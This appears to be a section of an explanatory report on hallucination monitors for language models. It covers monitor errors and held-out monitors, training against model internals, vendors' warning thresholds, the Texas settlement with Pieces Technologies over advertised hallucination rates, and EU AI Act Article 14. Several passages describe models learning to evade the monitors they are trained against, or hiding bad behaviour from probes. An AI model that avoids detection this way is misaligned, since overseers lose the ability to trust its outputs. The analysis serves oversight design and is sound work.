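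The kind of mistake a monitor makes may matter more than its accuracy. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were right only 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, whereas real monitors tend to miss the same kinds of cheating every time. A high AUC at launch is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will keep working if it is used in training.

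### Keeping one monitor out of training

The usual safeguard is to reserve one monitor for testing. The model has probably improved if training lowers the scores of both this monitor and the one used in training, but if only the latter's scores fall, the model has probably learned to avoid detection. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the concern behind this safeguard, that training against a technique for reading a model's internals eventually makes the technique less reliable. Goodfire is the company where Prasad and colleagues work.

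Another post on the same forum, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argues against treating such training as forbidden, because all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and a model's internals may reveal things that its text doesn't, such as whether it acted for the right reasons. If training defeats one probe, a different kind may still work. According to the post, refitting the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, is a bigger concern because it could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. One commenter replies that developers who train against internals and then see no bad behaviour can't tell whether they have fixed it or hidden it.

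Goodfire leaders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accept that these methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

A reserved monitor is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the training monitor. In Wong's coding task, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. An operator that trains against a probe should therefore reserve a quite different monitor, such as a source check. It should also avoid using the reserved monitor to choose between model versions, because picking the version with the lowest scores is a mild form of training on them.

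Human fact-checking is the best final test of the score. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a similar check on a probe that detects reasoning written for show, after the model has already settled on its answer. It compared the probe's scores with labels from another method and found an AUC of 1.0 on one coding benchmark, both before and after training. The same comparison for hallucinations requires new labels, because the existing ones describe the old model's errors.

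### The seller sets the threshold

The company that sells the answers usually also decides when to warn people about them. Li and Aral found that orange highlights made people less willing to trust and share an answer, so a company that wants repeat customers has a reason to raise the threshold for warnings. Warnings would then be rarer, and the product would look more accurate even though its answers hadn't changed. The company could also label unflagged text "verified" when "no problem found" would be more accurate.

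Business customers can put pressure in the other direction. They can test a product before they buy it, and a hospital or law firm harmed by a missed error may cancel its contract. People using a free chatbot have much less power.

Published error rates help only if readers know what the company counted. Suppose 5% of details are wrong, each answer has 20 details, errors are independent, and the company considers one error in 100 severe. It could truthfully advertise that 0.05% of details are severely wrong, that 5% of details are wrong, or that 64% of answers contain at least one error.

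A useful report on a monitor would define what counts as an error and the unit being scored. It would give recall and the false positive rate for each subject, along with the model version, the test date and the number of hallucinations in the sample. An outside tester should choose the questions and keep them secret so that the company can't tune its monitor to them. The tester also needs to see the threshold and warning wording used for customers, because a good detector with a high threshold may show almost no warnings.

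Users need much less information. A panel that opens from the score might read: "This checks names, dates and prices. In our March test, it caught about 7 in 10 errors. Many flagged details are correct, and unflagged ones can be wrong."

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These are the same number, and a reader can't tell from either one what counts as severe or whether the company was counting summaries, sentences or facts.

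It is very hard to demonstrate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so supporting that claim would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check, but checking only the summaries that software flagged would have left out every error the software missed.

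The Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the rates Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said the announcement misrepresented the settlement, which included no financial penalty. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rates were accurate.

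WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises the settlement's terms. For five years, when Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its monitoring procedures or the meaning of its measures. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients.

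Rangel (2024) writes in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the state will monitor compliance periodically. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the Attorney General could rescind the agreement after one year.

The agreement doesn't oblige Pieces to show hospital staff a hallucination score or to reach any particular accuracy. If Pieces did show a score, the ban on misrepresentation would be the most relevant term. For example, calling an uncalibrated score "the chance of an error" could breach it. The agreement binds only Pieces, but other companies face similar risks. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using existing consumer protection and advertising laws to police AI products.

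### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions about baggage fees is not normally high-risk, but a system that uses the same language model to rank job applicants generally is.

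The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

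| | Pieces settlement | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Pieces | High-risk AI systems in the EU |
| Requires a displayed hallucination score | No | No |
| Sets a minimum accuracy for a score | No | No |
| Effect on a score that the product does show | Pieces must not misrepresent its accuracy or meaning | People overseeing the system must be able to interpret it correctly |
| Requires an outside audit | No, but an audit can replace some disclosures | No |

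A displayed score could help a provider comply, because it shows the person in charge where the system may be wrong. It could also worsen automation bias. A recruiter who sees one flagged date in a summary of an applicant's career may assume the rest is correct, and reject the applicant over an invented employment gap that the monitor missed.

Article 14 doesn't specify how to test for this. A provider could plant unflagged errors in the summaries and see whether recruiters catch fewer of them when the score is on screen. If they do, the display is weakening the oversight it was meant to support.
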